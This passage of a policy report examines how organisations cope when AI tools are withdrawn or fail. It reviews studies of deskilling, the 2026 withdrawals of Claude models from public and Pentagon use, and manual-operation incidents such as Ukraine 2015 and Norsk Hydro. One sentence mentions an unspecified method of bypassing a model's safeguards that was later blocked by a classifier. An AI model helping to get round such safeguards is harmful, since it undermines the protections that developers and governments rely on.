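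The Norwegian design is closer to a withdrawal because the doctors stopped using the AI altogether, while the Polish doctors still used it on other days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any harm may fade once the AI is gone. But the experienced Norwegian doctors found no more polyps with the AI than without it, so they may never have relied on it. The trial was also too small to rule out a fall of about five points in that group.

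*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) covers three years at a Japanese centre with AI in half of its examination rooms. Among 4,712 matched patients, detection in the rooms without AI did not decline, but doctors also gain experience over three years, which could hide a small loss of skill. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found no direct evidence of lost skill among doctors other than the Polish study.

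Together, these studies suggest that a large loss of skill within months is unlikely for this task. They are weaker evidence for infrastructure, because the doctors still handled the camera and watched the screen themselves while the AI only advised. An operator whose AI runs the pumps directly may get no practice.

### Losing a skill and never acquiring it

Experienced operators may lose a skill they stop practising, while recruits who have always worked with AI may never acquire it. Most randomised trials of AI study the second problem, because they test people who are learning something new.

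Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with a software library that none of them had used before. Half of them, chosen at random, had an AI assistant. In a quiz without AI straight afterwards, the AI group scored about 4 points lower out of 27, or roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap in scores was widest on questions about finding errors, the skill people would need most when taking over from a faulty AI. The group without AI probably did better on these questions because it had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them.

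Larger trials have had mixed results on whether AI harms learning. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes one by Bastani and colleagues with about 1,000 high-school students. Students who practised mathematics with GPT-4 did 48% better during practice than those who practised without AI, but 17% worse in a later exam without it. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127% and did not detectably lower exam scores. In another trial, with 120 students, those who had studied with a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later.

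In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 undergraduates 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay about it. Students who were allowed to use AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than those who were not on a test taken immediately afterward without AI, and 3.9 points higher a week later. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) also reports no harm to adults' performance after an AI assistant was removed, and a modest benefit for those with less education.

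How people use the AI may explain much of the disagreement. Most of Contractor and Reyes' students asked it to explain things, and the few who mainly had it write for them lost their advantage within a week. Among Shen and Tamkin's programmers, the seven who asked only about concepts averaged 65% on the quiz, while the four who had the AI do all the coding averaged 39%. But participants chose how to use the AI, and better learners may ask better questions. Fan points out that no trial has yet randomly assigned people to do more or less of the thinking.

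Experience may matter too. Contractor and Reyes cite a trial in which senior patent lawyers did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant, while junior ones did not. Yet Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared six doctors in Poland and found that those who had trained with AI later performed better on quality measures. With so few doctors, the result could easily reflect differences between the individuals rather than their training. Training with AI therefore does not necessarily make staff dependent on it, but a utility would be unwise to assume that recruits learn to run a plant by watching an AI do it.

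### The first minutes without AI

People can also do worse after losing an AI for reasons that have little to do with skill. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) ran three randomised experiments with 1,222 people. In the second, people worked on fraction problems with or without AI, then did three more without it. Those who had lost the AI solved 71% of these, and those who had never had it solved 77%. In the third, which tested reading comprehension, those who had lost the AI solved 76%, compared with 89% for the others, and they also skipped more questions.

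The AI group probably did worse because they had practised less during the session and were less willing to make an effort, since people don't forget how to add fractions in a quarter of an hour. Their pay did not depend on their answers, and a control-room crew in a real emergency would presumably try harder. Liu and colleagues tested people immediately, so they do not know whether the effect lasts. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) similarly points out that this whole group of experiments does not establish lasting loss of skill.

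Skilled people may also fail to understand the particular system that an AI leaves them. *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which 54 computing students built a small web game. Some used an AI agent that edited their code directly, and the rest used a chatbot that gave only short, general examples. The agent's users produced more accurate code but understood it much less well, by more than 0.8 standard deviations. When they then had to extend the game without the agent, their better starting code gave them only a small advantage. Similarly, if an AI has rearranged a water network's valves overnight, even an excellent operator needs a record of what it changed and why, as in an ordinary shift handover.

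### Evidence over several years

The longest-running evidence comes from students. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from the mathematics platform ALEKS to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with graph problems, which are harder to hand over. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, college students' study time on word problems fell by 27% relative to graph problems. In supervised tests, the odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25%, also relative to graph problems. If 70% of students used to get a question right, a drop of that size would leave about 64% getting it right.

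The estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 2% to 44%, and the records do not show which students used AI. But the odds rose sharply in unsupervised tests, where students could still use a chatbot. A harder curriculum or weaker students would not produce that pattern. An infrastructure operator could be misled in the same way if it judged its staff only by their results with the AI on.

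### Pilots and controllers

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in which automation did varying amounts of the work. The more it did, the better people performed in routine conditions and the worse they performed when it failed. Performance after a failure suffered most when the automation went beyond analysing information and began choosing what to do. This supports keeping people involved in decisions wherever a human crew is the fallback, though experiments of this kind usually last hours rather than years.

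Airline pilots are the best-studied professionals who have to take over from automation. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) asked 126 of them to fly a landing approach by hand in a simulator. Long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, were less accurate than short-haul pilots, and recent practice mattered more than total experience. The researchers compared different pilots rather than following the same ones over time, so something other than practice may explain part of the gap.

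Casner and colleagues (2014) tested 16 pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator and found that their hand-flying skills were mostly intact, even among those who rarely practised. The pilots had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out what to do next and noticing failed instruments. If the same holds for a water utility, staff who have relied on an AI for years may still be able to operate the valves but struggle to decide which ones to open or close.

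Metzger and Parasuraman (2005) gave experienced air traffic controllers a tool that predicted conflicts, meaning aircraft coming too close to each other. The tool helped when it was accurate, but when it missed a conflict, controllers were less likely to notice the conflict than when they worked without the tool. That is a good reason to remove an unreliable AI quickly, but the experiment simulated a failure within a session. None of these studies followed controllers or control-room operators after their employer took away a tool they had used for years, which is the evidence a withdrawal plan most needs.

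### How much practice is enough

Unused skills fade at different speeds. Winfred Arthur and colleagues (1998) combined the results of 53 studies and found an average loss of 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without practice. After that gap, the average person performed worse than about 92% of people had at the end of training. People lost skill at mental tasks faster than at physical ones, which fits the results for the 747 pilots.

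A trial of chest compressions suggests how often people need to practise an emergency skill. Anderson and colleagues (2019) randomly assigned health workers to practise on a manikin every 1, 3, 6 or 12 months. After a year, 58% of the monthly group met a demanding standard, compared with 26%, 21% and 15% of those who practised every 3, 6 and 12 months. The monthly group had only 26 people, and running a power grid is very different from resuscitation. Still, the result is a reason to doubt that one drill a year, common in grid restoration, keeps everyone ready.

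Van de Sande and colleagues recommend that hospitals schedule periods of work or simulation with the AI off, and measure performance with and without AI separately. Managers should make sure that the AI is off, because in an early pilot of Shen and Tamkin's experiment, 35% of the people told to work without AI used it anyway.

Simulators let crews practise rare failures without risk to customers. In a 1992 review of flight training, Hays and colleagues found that jet pilots learned more from a combination of simulator and aircraft than from the aircraft alone. That supports using simulators alongside real practice, but not instead of it. A simulator also reproduces only the faults its designers thought of, so a crew trained entirely on one might never learn that a particular valve sticks in cold weather.

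Researchers know much less about how quickly people recover a skill after years of relying on AI. None of the colonoscopy or programming studies retrained people and timed their recovery. A utility therefore cannot look up whether its operators would need two shifts or two months. It could find out by testing staff on every shift after the AI is removed, until their results stop improving.

### From individuals to crews

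Almost all of these experiments tested people one at a time, but infrastructure depends on crews. To restore a grid without its control computers, for example, people at several sites have to coordinate by voice. Operators who each pass a test alone may do badly together if they have never practised doing so. A good crew can also make up for one member's weakness, so individual tests can underestimate how well a crew would perform as well as overestimate it.

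Crews also change over the years. Suppose a water utility has 20 operators who have all run the network by hand, and needs 12 such operators to do so again. Each year 10% of them leave, and their replacements learn the job only with AI. After four years about 13 of the original operators remain, and after five years fewer than 12. The utility can then no longer run the network by hand, even if the remaining operators have forgotten nothing. A three-month study of the original operators would have found no loss of skill.

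A company with many similar control rooms could produce better evidence. It could choose half of them at random to run one shift a month without AI, then test every crew once a year, including the newest recruits. After five years it would know whether the monthly shifts had kept crews able to meet minimum service, and what the shifts had cost.

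## Observed cases: AI services that were withdrawn or failed

Experiments have not shown how control-room staff cope after losing a tool they have used for years, because researchers can rarely take such a tool away. But sometimes a government or a breakdown removes an AI from one group of people and not from another. Researchers can then compare the two groups, which is called a natural experiment. The best-documented cases come from chatbots, programming and military intelligence rather than power or water, so they are better evidence of how a withdrawal unfolds than of the harm it would do to a utility.

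### The June 2026 withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It also offered a version with fewer safeguards, Claude Mythos 5, but only to a limited number of infrastructure companies and cyber-defenders, through a programme it ran with the government. According to Perez, that programme had about fifty partner organisations from early April.

On 12 June the US Commerce Department issued an export-control directive that barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from both models. No US statute specifies who may halt an AI. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) times the order at 5.21 p.m. Eastern time. Users had lost Fable by about 10 p.m., so anyone who learned of the order from that statement had less than five hours to prepare.

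The withdrawal affected all users because Anthropic could not sort them by nationality. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a client note from the law firm Greenberg Traurig, advises AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls that can do this. With such controls, most American users would have kept access. A hospital with foreign doctors would have lost the model for only some of its staff, which is easier to manage because colleagues can share the work.

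Access returned in stages. The government had been worried about a method of bypassing Fable's safeguards, and Anthropic trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block that method. The government had loosened its restrictions on Mythos by 26 June, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July. Some of the cyber-defenders may therefore have waited about two weeks for access, while the public waited nearly three.

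All of Anthropic's other models stayed available. A company that had moved its work to Fable could go back to the Claude model it was using on 8 June, or try a rival's. Only the providers' usage records would show how many customers did each. Even a cyber-defender that lost Mythos would find it hard to tell how much harm the loss did. If Mythos would have found a serious flaw on 15 June and the defender found it on 1 July instead, the delay does harm only if an attacker found the flaw in between.

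The availability of other models also weakened the case for the order. Anthropic argued that the bypass exposed only minor software flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them too. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but if it was right, withdrawing Fable caused users little disruption and removed little danger, because other models could do the same things.

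The withdrawal of Fable was a mild test of dependence. Anthropic described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people, but it was only three days old. Nobody could have forgotten how to do a job in that time, few organisations could have dismissed staff or scrapped equipment because of the model, and any process it had replaced was probably still in working order. The interruption lasted about six times as long as the period of use. If the same order had come after three years, customers would have had far less to go back to, with the same few hours' notice.

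### Removing Claude from defence work

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had used Claude for much longer. According to Scientific American's *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, Anthropic became the first AI company to clear the Pentagon's security hurdles for classified work in late 2024. A source told CBS News that Claude's main task was sifting large numbers of intelligence reports (*Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*). Claude also worked inside Maven Smart System, a Palantir platform that analyses intelligence and helps to select targets.

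Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon demanded a contract allowing all lawful uses, and Anthropic refused. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced a ban on 27 February 2026 and formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk on 3 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the 6 March order, which required removal "as soon as practical" and within 180 days.

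Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) reports that the deadline then moved from 27 August, six months after Hegseth's announcement, to 2 September under the March order and 29 September under a nearly identical order of 2 April. The Air Force issued its own order on 21 May, and its research laboratory sent contractors a formal notice on 9 July. By then 98 of the 180 days that began in April had passed, although some contractors had heard earlier. If a utility's plan allows suppliers six months, they may likewise have only about three left by the time the instruction reaches them.

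Contractors also had to find out where they were using Claude, including inside programs bought from other companies. The laboratory asked for a complete list by 1 August, just over three weeks after its notice. By comparison, New York's utilities had 60 days to inventory their AI and were not asked to remove any of it.

Reuters' *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (2026) describes exemptions for "rare and extraordinary circumstances", limited to critical national-security work with no workable alternative. A unit had to submit a plan for managing the risk, and only the Pentagon's chief information officer could approve it. The rule is worth copying because each exemption request identifies a system that its users believe they cannot replace.

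### What the replacement cost

Most of the published evidence on cost comes from interviews in the first weeks. In a Reuters report carried by Air Force Times (2026), Joe Saunders, head of the contractor RunSafe Security, estimated that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Palantir would have to rebuild parts of Maven, because its developers had created many of the instructions and automated workflows with Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. Some staff went back to searching large datasets by hand in Excel. The report gives no total cost in dollars.

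A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that it was simple to remove one model and install another. Security reviews, rebuilding workflows and changing the habits of the people involved took longer. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official who studies how people rely on automation, pointed out that experienced users had learned where Claude tended to go wrong. With a new model, they might keep checking for Claude's mistakes and miss the new ones. A utility that switches to a second provider would face the same problem, even if the second model were just as accurate on average.

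Some of the expertise also belonged to the supplier. Fortune (2026) reported that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called Anthropic "deeply embedded" in the department and said rivals had done less to place engineers with customers. When a supplier leaves, its engineers go too, so an operator should include them when assessing how much it depends on that supplier.

The move was faster than the early estimates suggested. In March the Pentagon's chief AI officer said it would take more than a month just to begin replacing the Anthropic products in use in the war with Iran (Bloomberg, *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says*, 2026). By 10 September about 90% of classified work had moved to other models, and Maven had moved "months ago", Michael told reporters (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*, 2026). If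 "months" means at least two, Palantir finished moving Maven within about four months of the March order. On 6 October a Korean report citing the BBC described the removal as done (정, *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출*, 2026). It had taken longer than planned because Claude was in so many systems.

Michael had led the negotiations with Anthropic, so he had reason to present the move as a success. He said Maven's users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT and found xAI's Grok much faster, but users' preferences are weak evidence of accuracy. An independent check would compare how often analysts missed something important before and after the switch. Michael conceded that relying on a single model had been a mistake.

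The case gives much more reason for confidence in replacing one AI with another than in working without AI. A retired admiral told CBS News that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with AI doing analysis that used to take days. If so, people could not have taken over at that pace. The Pentagon never asked them to, and kept Claude running during a war while it prepared the replacements. According to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic's lawyers argued that the department contradicted itself by calling the company a risk while requiring it to keep supplying Claude for up to six months. An orderly phase-out usually needs this kind of cooperation from the supplier. A bankrupt supplier could not have provided it, and a compromised model would have been too dangerous to keep running.

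### Why some users waited

Some staff delayed on purpose. Air Force Times describes Pentagon users who were "slow-rolling" the removal of Claude because they were still building workflows with it. It also reports that the chief information officer of one federal agency planned to wait, hoping for a settlement before the deadline. Others wanted to remove Claude so that they could return to it quickly.

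Waiting can be sensible for each office. Suppose moving to a new model costs 10 if an office starts now and 15 if it rushes at the end. If the chance of a settlement is q, waiting costs 15(1 − q) on average, which is less than 10 whenever q is above one third. An office that thinks a settlement is as likely as not will therefore wait. If every office waits and no settlement comes, they all need the same contractors in the last month, and the cost of rushing rises well above 15. Intermediate deadlines reduce the problem by making offices start before they know how the dispute will end. The research laboratory's deadline of 1 September, four weeks before the department's, had some of this effect.

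The courts have not settled the dispute. On 27 August a federal judge in California blocked the wider blacklist but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, 2026, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington, ruling two to one under a different law, upheld the exclusion of Claude from the department's systems. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that it would grant the request. A victory for Anthropic might let contractors return to Claude, but the Pentagon could still choose other suppliers. Any contractor that returned after deleting its old workflows would have to rebuild them.

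### Measuring dependence from bans and outages

Neither American case had a proper comparison group, because everyone lost Fable and almost every defence user had to leave Claude. Italy provided one in 2023. At the end of March, its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country for about four weeks, while programmers elsewhere in Europe kept access.

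Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024), in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, used this difference to study more than 36,000 users of GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. Their method, called difference-in-differences, subtracts the change among people who kept the AI from the change among people who lost it:

effect = (Italy after − Italy before) − (elsewhere after − elsewhere before).

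In an invented example, Italian programmers go from 10 code changes a week to 9, while a comparison group goes from 10 to 10.5. A simple before-and-after comparison would estimate the effect of the ban as −1. Subtracting the comparison group's increase of 0.5 gives −1.5 and removes the effect of anything that influenced both groups, such as a public holiday.

After Italy banned ChatGPT, less experienced programmers there briefly produced more and better work, while experienced ones became less productive on routine tasks. The first result is surprising if less experienced programmers depend more on AI. Beginners may have been accepting poor answers from the early 2023 version of ChatGPT and spending hours fixing them, while experts knew which tasks it could do.

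These are averages over all Italian users, many of whom had probably never opened ChatGPT. In the invented example, if only 30% of the Italians had used it and the ban did not affect the rest, an average loss of 1.5 changes a week would mean a loss of 5 per ChatGPT user. The ban was also easy to evade. In an earlier version of the paper, with about 8,000 programmers, Kreitmeir and Raschky found that Italian output fell by around half in the first two working days and then recovered, while interest in tools for getting around internet blocks rose. In the later version, with more users and daily data, they replaced that estimate with effects that depend on experience, so the 50% figure is not a sound measure of dependence.

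The Italian result is also old. ChatGPT had been public for only four months when Italy banned it, and programmers mostly copied short pieces of code from it by hand. By the time the Pentagon's developers lost access to Claude Code in 2026, they were using it widely to write software. A ban like Italy's would interrupt much more of programmers' work today.

Outages offer another comparison because they start without warning and affect only some hours. Cheng, Lin and Zhao (2024), in *Does Generative AI Facilitate Investor Trading?*, compared stock trading during ChatGPT outages with trading at other times. Trading volume fell during the outages, and it fell more for companies that had just released news, which investors would want help interpreting. This suggests that some investors waited for the chatbot to come back, but it doesn't show that they were unable to trade. A similar pause in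 a bank's payments would do more harm.

Diaries can record what such figures omit. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers who went without language models and wrote about the experience. People can note which tasks they postponed, which colleague they asked for help and which job they had forgotten how to start, but a diary cannot show how much less they produced than they would have with the AI. A hospital could use both methods during its next outage by timing each task and asking staff afterwards what they had left undone.

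### What decides the outcome

The cases differ in four ways that matter for infrastructure.

| Case | Notice | Substitutes | Depth of integration | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Less than five hours | Older Claude models and rivals' models | Three days of use | 19 days for Fable |
| Claude in defence | 180 days, later extended | Models from OpenAI, Google and xAI | More than a year, with workflows built around it | Open-ended |
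| ChatGPT in Italy | Almost none | Search engines, other tools and ways around the block | Four months of use | About four weeks |

A simple formula shows how these factors combine. Let N be the notice, L the length of the interruption, and T the time to substitute, counted from the day the operator learns of the withdrawal. The time the operator spends with neither the AI nor a replacement is

G = min(L, max(0, T − N)).

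Suppose an operator needs 90 days to install and test a replacement. If the AI is interrupted for 19 days without notice, it returns before the replacement is ready, and the gap is 19 days. If the AI is withdrawn permanently with 30 days' notice, the gap is 60 days. With 180 days' notice, there is no gap. Good substitutes shorten the replacement time, T, and deep integration lengthens it. The harm from a gap depends on how far service falls below its minimum, which G, the length of the gap, does not measure.

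By this formula, the three cases were mild for different reasons. T was probably only hours for most Fable users, because their previous model still worked. The Pentagon's T was several months, but the department chose N itself and extended it. In Italy, T was short for anyone willing to evade the block. An operator as deeply integrated as the Pentagon, with the notice that Fable's users had, would fare far worse than any of them. If its T were four months, it would have no replacement at any point during a 19-day withdrawal.

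Notice and preparation also affect each other. The Pentagon had six months of notice but did less than six months of work, because orders moved slowly and some offices waited. T is also longer when many organisations need substitutes at the same time. Three cases are too few to estimate the size of these effects, especially as all four factors changed from one case to the next. These are also only the cases that became public, and a company that quietly removes an AI has little reason to publish the details, whether the removal went well or badly.

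### Losses that nobody has observed

In all of these cases, the other AI providers kept working. A technical failure can disable many services at once, as when a fault at the internet company Cloudflare interrupted ChatGPT and many unrelated websites in November 2025, but that outage ended within hours. If several providers were unavailable for weeks, users would lose the substitutes that made the June withdrawal bearable. A government order could cause this. Anthropic warned that applying the standard used against Fable to the whole industry would essentially halt new models from every leading developer, though older models would presumably have stayed in service.

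Even the loss of one provider could overload the rest. Suppose three providers of equal size each run at 80% of their capacity. If one fails and all its customers move, the other two face demand of 120% of their capacity, and a sixth of all requests go unanswered. If two fail, the remaining provider can answer about 42% of requests. Each customer may have tested switching to a second provider and found that it worked, because the others were not switching at the same time. Operators of minimum services would need either a contract that gives them priority or a method that uses no outside AI.

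Even less is known about removing an AI that directly controls equipment. Kahn told Scientific American that Claude was not connected to anything that acts in the physical world, such as a weapon, and that its use was closer to that of a chatbot than an independent agent. An analyst could reject a poor answer from the new model. An intelligence summary that arrives a day late creates a backlog, but a reservoir keeps filling after its controller stops. None of the observed cases tested whether a backup would take over before the water reached its limit, or whether a crew could run the pumps for 19 days.

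## Case reports: infrastructure run by hand and technologies removed

Power companies and factories have had to run equipment by hand for weeks after losing older technology, and telephone companies have removed equipment from working networks on government orders. These cases provide some evidence of how long recovery takes when people lose computers they have relied on for years, but poor evidence of how an AI might fail, because hardly any of the technology was AI.

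### Ukraine, December 2015

At about 3.30 p.m. on 23 December 2015, attackers cut power to about 225,000 customers of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine. CISA's *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, which draws on interviews with staff, reports that the attackers also disabled computers and communications equipment to slow the recovery. The companies sent staff to the substations. According to SANS, a cybersecurity training organisation, they switched the equipment from automatic to manual and closed the circuit breakers by hand. All customers had power again within three to six hours.

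One of the companies, Kyivoblenergo, lost 30 substations serving 80,000 customers and reconnected everyone in less than three and a half hours. The speed of such a recovery depends heavily on the number of crews. If a crew needs 45 minutes to reach a substation and switch it back on, eight crews can visit 30 substations in three hours but would need more than a day to visit 300. SANS warns that utilities more reliant on automation may be unable to restore large parts of their systems by sending out crews.

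The outage did limited harm. Sobczak and Behr (2016), in *Inside the Ukrainian hack that put U.S. grid on high alert*, report that hospitals had backup generators and that the weather was unusually mild for December. SANS and E-ISAC's *Analysis of the Cyber Attack on the Ukrainian Power Grid* (2016) rates the effect on the power system as low, because the outage was short and affected a small share of the country's customers.

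Returning to normal operation took far longer than restoring power. All three companies were still working under constraints two months later, and Sobczak and Behr write that the worst-hit spent months in manual mode because they could not trust their networks. Some of the damaged communications devices were beyond repair, so SANS and E-ISAC advise utilities to work out how many spares they would need. A utility that removes a compromised AI could also take months to return to normal operation.

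### Norsk Hydro, March 2019

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer with plants in 40 countries, discovered in the early hours of 19 March 2019 that malicious software was locking its files. The company shut down its network and servers before it fully understood the problem. In that respect the case resembles withdrawing an AI that an operator suspects but has not had time to investigate.

According to the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority's *Ransomware taught key lessons*, most of the company had to manage without its computers for six to eight weeks. Most factories could keep running at first because their machines did not depend directly on the company's network. But the factories had lost their order books and customer lists, so staff did not know what to make or where to send it. Some staff searched wastepaper baskets for printed orders.

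BloombergQuint's *How to Survive a Ransomware Attack Without Paying The Ransom* describes how staff at one plant had to improvise a paper system. They asked customers to text their orders, took old computers out of storage and bought nearly all the printers at a local shop. Salespeople, who could not do their usual work, put on safety gear and carried the paper orders to the factory floor.

The attack barely disrupted a plant at Lichtervelde in Belgium, because its sales manager distrusted the computer system and printed all the orders every Monday. The attack came on a Tuesday, when the printout was a day old. By Sunday, it would have been almost a week out of date.

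Some of Hydro's machines had been automatic for so long that no current employee had ever run them by hand, so retired workers came back to help. Halvor Molland, Hydro's head of communications, thought newspapers exaggerated when they wrote that pensioners had saved the company. But he also said that Hydro had removed "a few too many buttons" and that it made sense to put some manual controls back. The number of retired workers who can run the machines shrinks every year, and Hydro had no guarantee that enough of them would volunteer.

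A week after the attack, Hydro (2019) reported that its worst-hit division, Extruded Solutions, was producing at 70% to 80% of its normal rate, while the other divisions were running normally, some with more manual work. It estimated that the first week had cost 300 to 350 million kroner, roughly 40% of the total of about 800 million that it later reported. *Hackers hit Norsk Hydro with ransomware. The company responded with transparency* (Briggs, 2019) gives a somewhat lower total of nearly $71 million. Hydro rebuilt its systems from backups kept separate from the main network.

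### The 2003 blackout in North America

On 14 August 2003, the control-room staff of FirstEnergy, an electric utility in Ohio, lost their computers without immediately knowing it, unlike the people in Ukraine and at Hydro. The U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004) reconstructs what happened.

At about 2.14 p.m. the alarm software stalled. The operators' screens stayed on, and the absence of alarms suggested that nothing was wrong. At 2.41 p.m. the server running the software failed. The software moved automatically to a backup server, still stalled, and the backup failed 13 minutes later. Computer staff restarted the main server at 3.08 p.m. and believed they had fixed the problem, but they did not ask the control room whether the alarms were working. An operator first told them about the alarms at 3.42 p.m., nearly an hour and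 a half after the software stalled.

By then, three major power lines had touched overgrown trees and shut down. Just after 4.10 p.m. the failures spread across the north-eastern United States and Ontario, cutting off an estimated 50 million people. Many had power again that night, but some parts of the United States were without it for four days, and parts of Ontario had rolling blackouts for more than a week. Estimates of the cost in the United States range from $4 billion to $10 billion.

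FirstEnergy's operators had a limited fallback for working without alarms, but no reason to think they needed it. A few instruments received readings directly from the grid, though these mostly showed frequency and were of little use. The telephones were more useful, as a neighbouring utility, a nuclear plant and two regional grid organisations all called with signs of trouble. When the neighbouring utility reported that a line had briefly disconnected, a FirstEnergy operator dismissed the information because the company's own system showed nothing wrong.

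A test alarm every ten minutes would have been a simple remedy. A missing test alarm would have alerted the operators by about 2.24 p.m., some 40 minutes before the first of the three lines failed. Testing an AI on known cases serves the same purpose.

Once FirstEnergy's staff knew the alarms had failed, they considered restarting the whole control system. They decided against it because the grid was already in a precarious state and a restart would have left them with even less information for an unknown time. Later that day, the company and the software's supplier established that only a full restart would fix the fault. Operators may face the same choice with a faulty AI that shares a system with tools they still need, and the choice gets harder the longer they take to notice the fault.

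### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty software update that affected 8.5 million computers (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft Windows devices*). CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many computers had already crashed and could not start properly, so they could not download the correction. Somebody had to start most of these in a restricted mode and delete the faulty file. If a company had encrypted its disks, the technician also needed a separate recovery key for each computer.

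At 15 minutes each, repairing 8.5 million computers would take about 2.1 million hours, or a year's work for more than 1,000 technicians. Companies finished most of the work in days because they worked at the same time, each with its own staff. CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said more than 97% of Windows sensors, the company's software on its customers' computers, were back online by 25 July, according to 9to5Mac. If that share applied to the affected computers, up to 255,000 of them were still out of action after six days.

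*CrowdStrike's Impact on the Fortune 500*, by the insurer Parametrix, estimates direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Health care lost the most, about $1.9 billion. *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage* found disruptions to nearly 1,100 online services at 759 US hospitals, though more than half of those services had no clinical role or could not be classified.

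Delta Air Lines cancelled 7,000 flights in five days, Raconteur reports, and later sued CrowdStrike for $500 million. Other large US airlines recovered sooner. Delta's problems continued after it repaired its computers because the software that matched crews to flights could not keep up with the backlog of changes. A fallback that can handle a normal day's work may therefore be too small, because staff also have to catch up on missed work.

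Parametrix found that industries relying on physical computers took longer to recover, and it regards this as evidence that cloud systems are resilient. A provider can repair a cloud model once for all its customers, but the customers can do nothing until it does. AI inside equipment may have to be repaired one device at a time. If a faulty update stopped a utility's smart meters from communicating, technicians might have to visit each one, and there are far more meters than substations.

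### The outages of November 2026

On Friday 13 November 2026 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) stopped flights from taking off anywhere in the country from about 3.30 p.m. until 8.15 p.m. According to the agency's account in Halldale Group's *FAA Statement on Nationwide Ground Stop* (2026), a flood of data on its telecommunications network disrupted radar and radio at 17 of its 22 regional control centres.

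About 3,500 aircraft were in the air when the halt began, and all of them landed safely. Some radar and radio channels still worked, which was enough to guide those aircraft down but not to handle new ones. Medical, police and military flights continued. The FAA in effect reduced air traffic control to a minimum service by refusing new work while it finished the work in progress. A hospital that lost its scheduling AI could do something similar by postponing routine admissions.

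Airlines cancelled about 12,462 flights that day, though not all because of the halt. Konkel (2026) reports in *Legacy tech issue led to FAA’s nationwide ground stop* that the halt delayed more than 10,000 flights. The FAA has not published a total cost.

The FAA blamed its old network rather than its modernisation programme. But the FAA's contractor L3Harris had been installing a new router at one of the two sites that produced the excess data, and sources told CBS News that a network update had caused the failure. Both explanations may be right if the old network could not cope with a fault in the new equipment. Replacing an AI in a working service carries a similar risk.

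Microsoft had an outage earlier the same week, and the Associated Press reported others at JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the National Security Agency. Officials found no evidence that the failures were linked or that a cyberattack had caused them, so the week is not an example of a cascading failure.

### Removing Huawei equipment

In all these cases, the technology failed before anybody could prepare. The removal of equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from telephone networks is closer to a planned withdrawal, because operators had to replace it while their customers kept making calls. The US and British governments considered the equipment a security risk.

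In the United States, the work has fallen mostly to small and rural companies and also covers equipment from ZTE, another Chinese manufacturer. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) runs a programme that reimburses companies with up to 10 million customers.

| Date | Cost and funding of the US programme |
|---|---|
| September 2020 | The FCC estimates the total cost at $1.84 billion |
| December 2020 | Congress provides $1.9 billion |
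| February 2022 | Companies ask for $5.6 billion |
| July 2022 | The FCC finds that approved costs come to $4.98 billion, and can pay 39.5% of them |
| December 2024 | Congress lets the FCC borrow the missing $3.08 billion |

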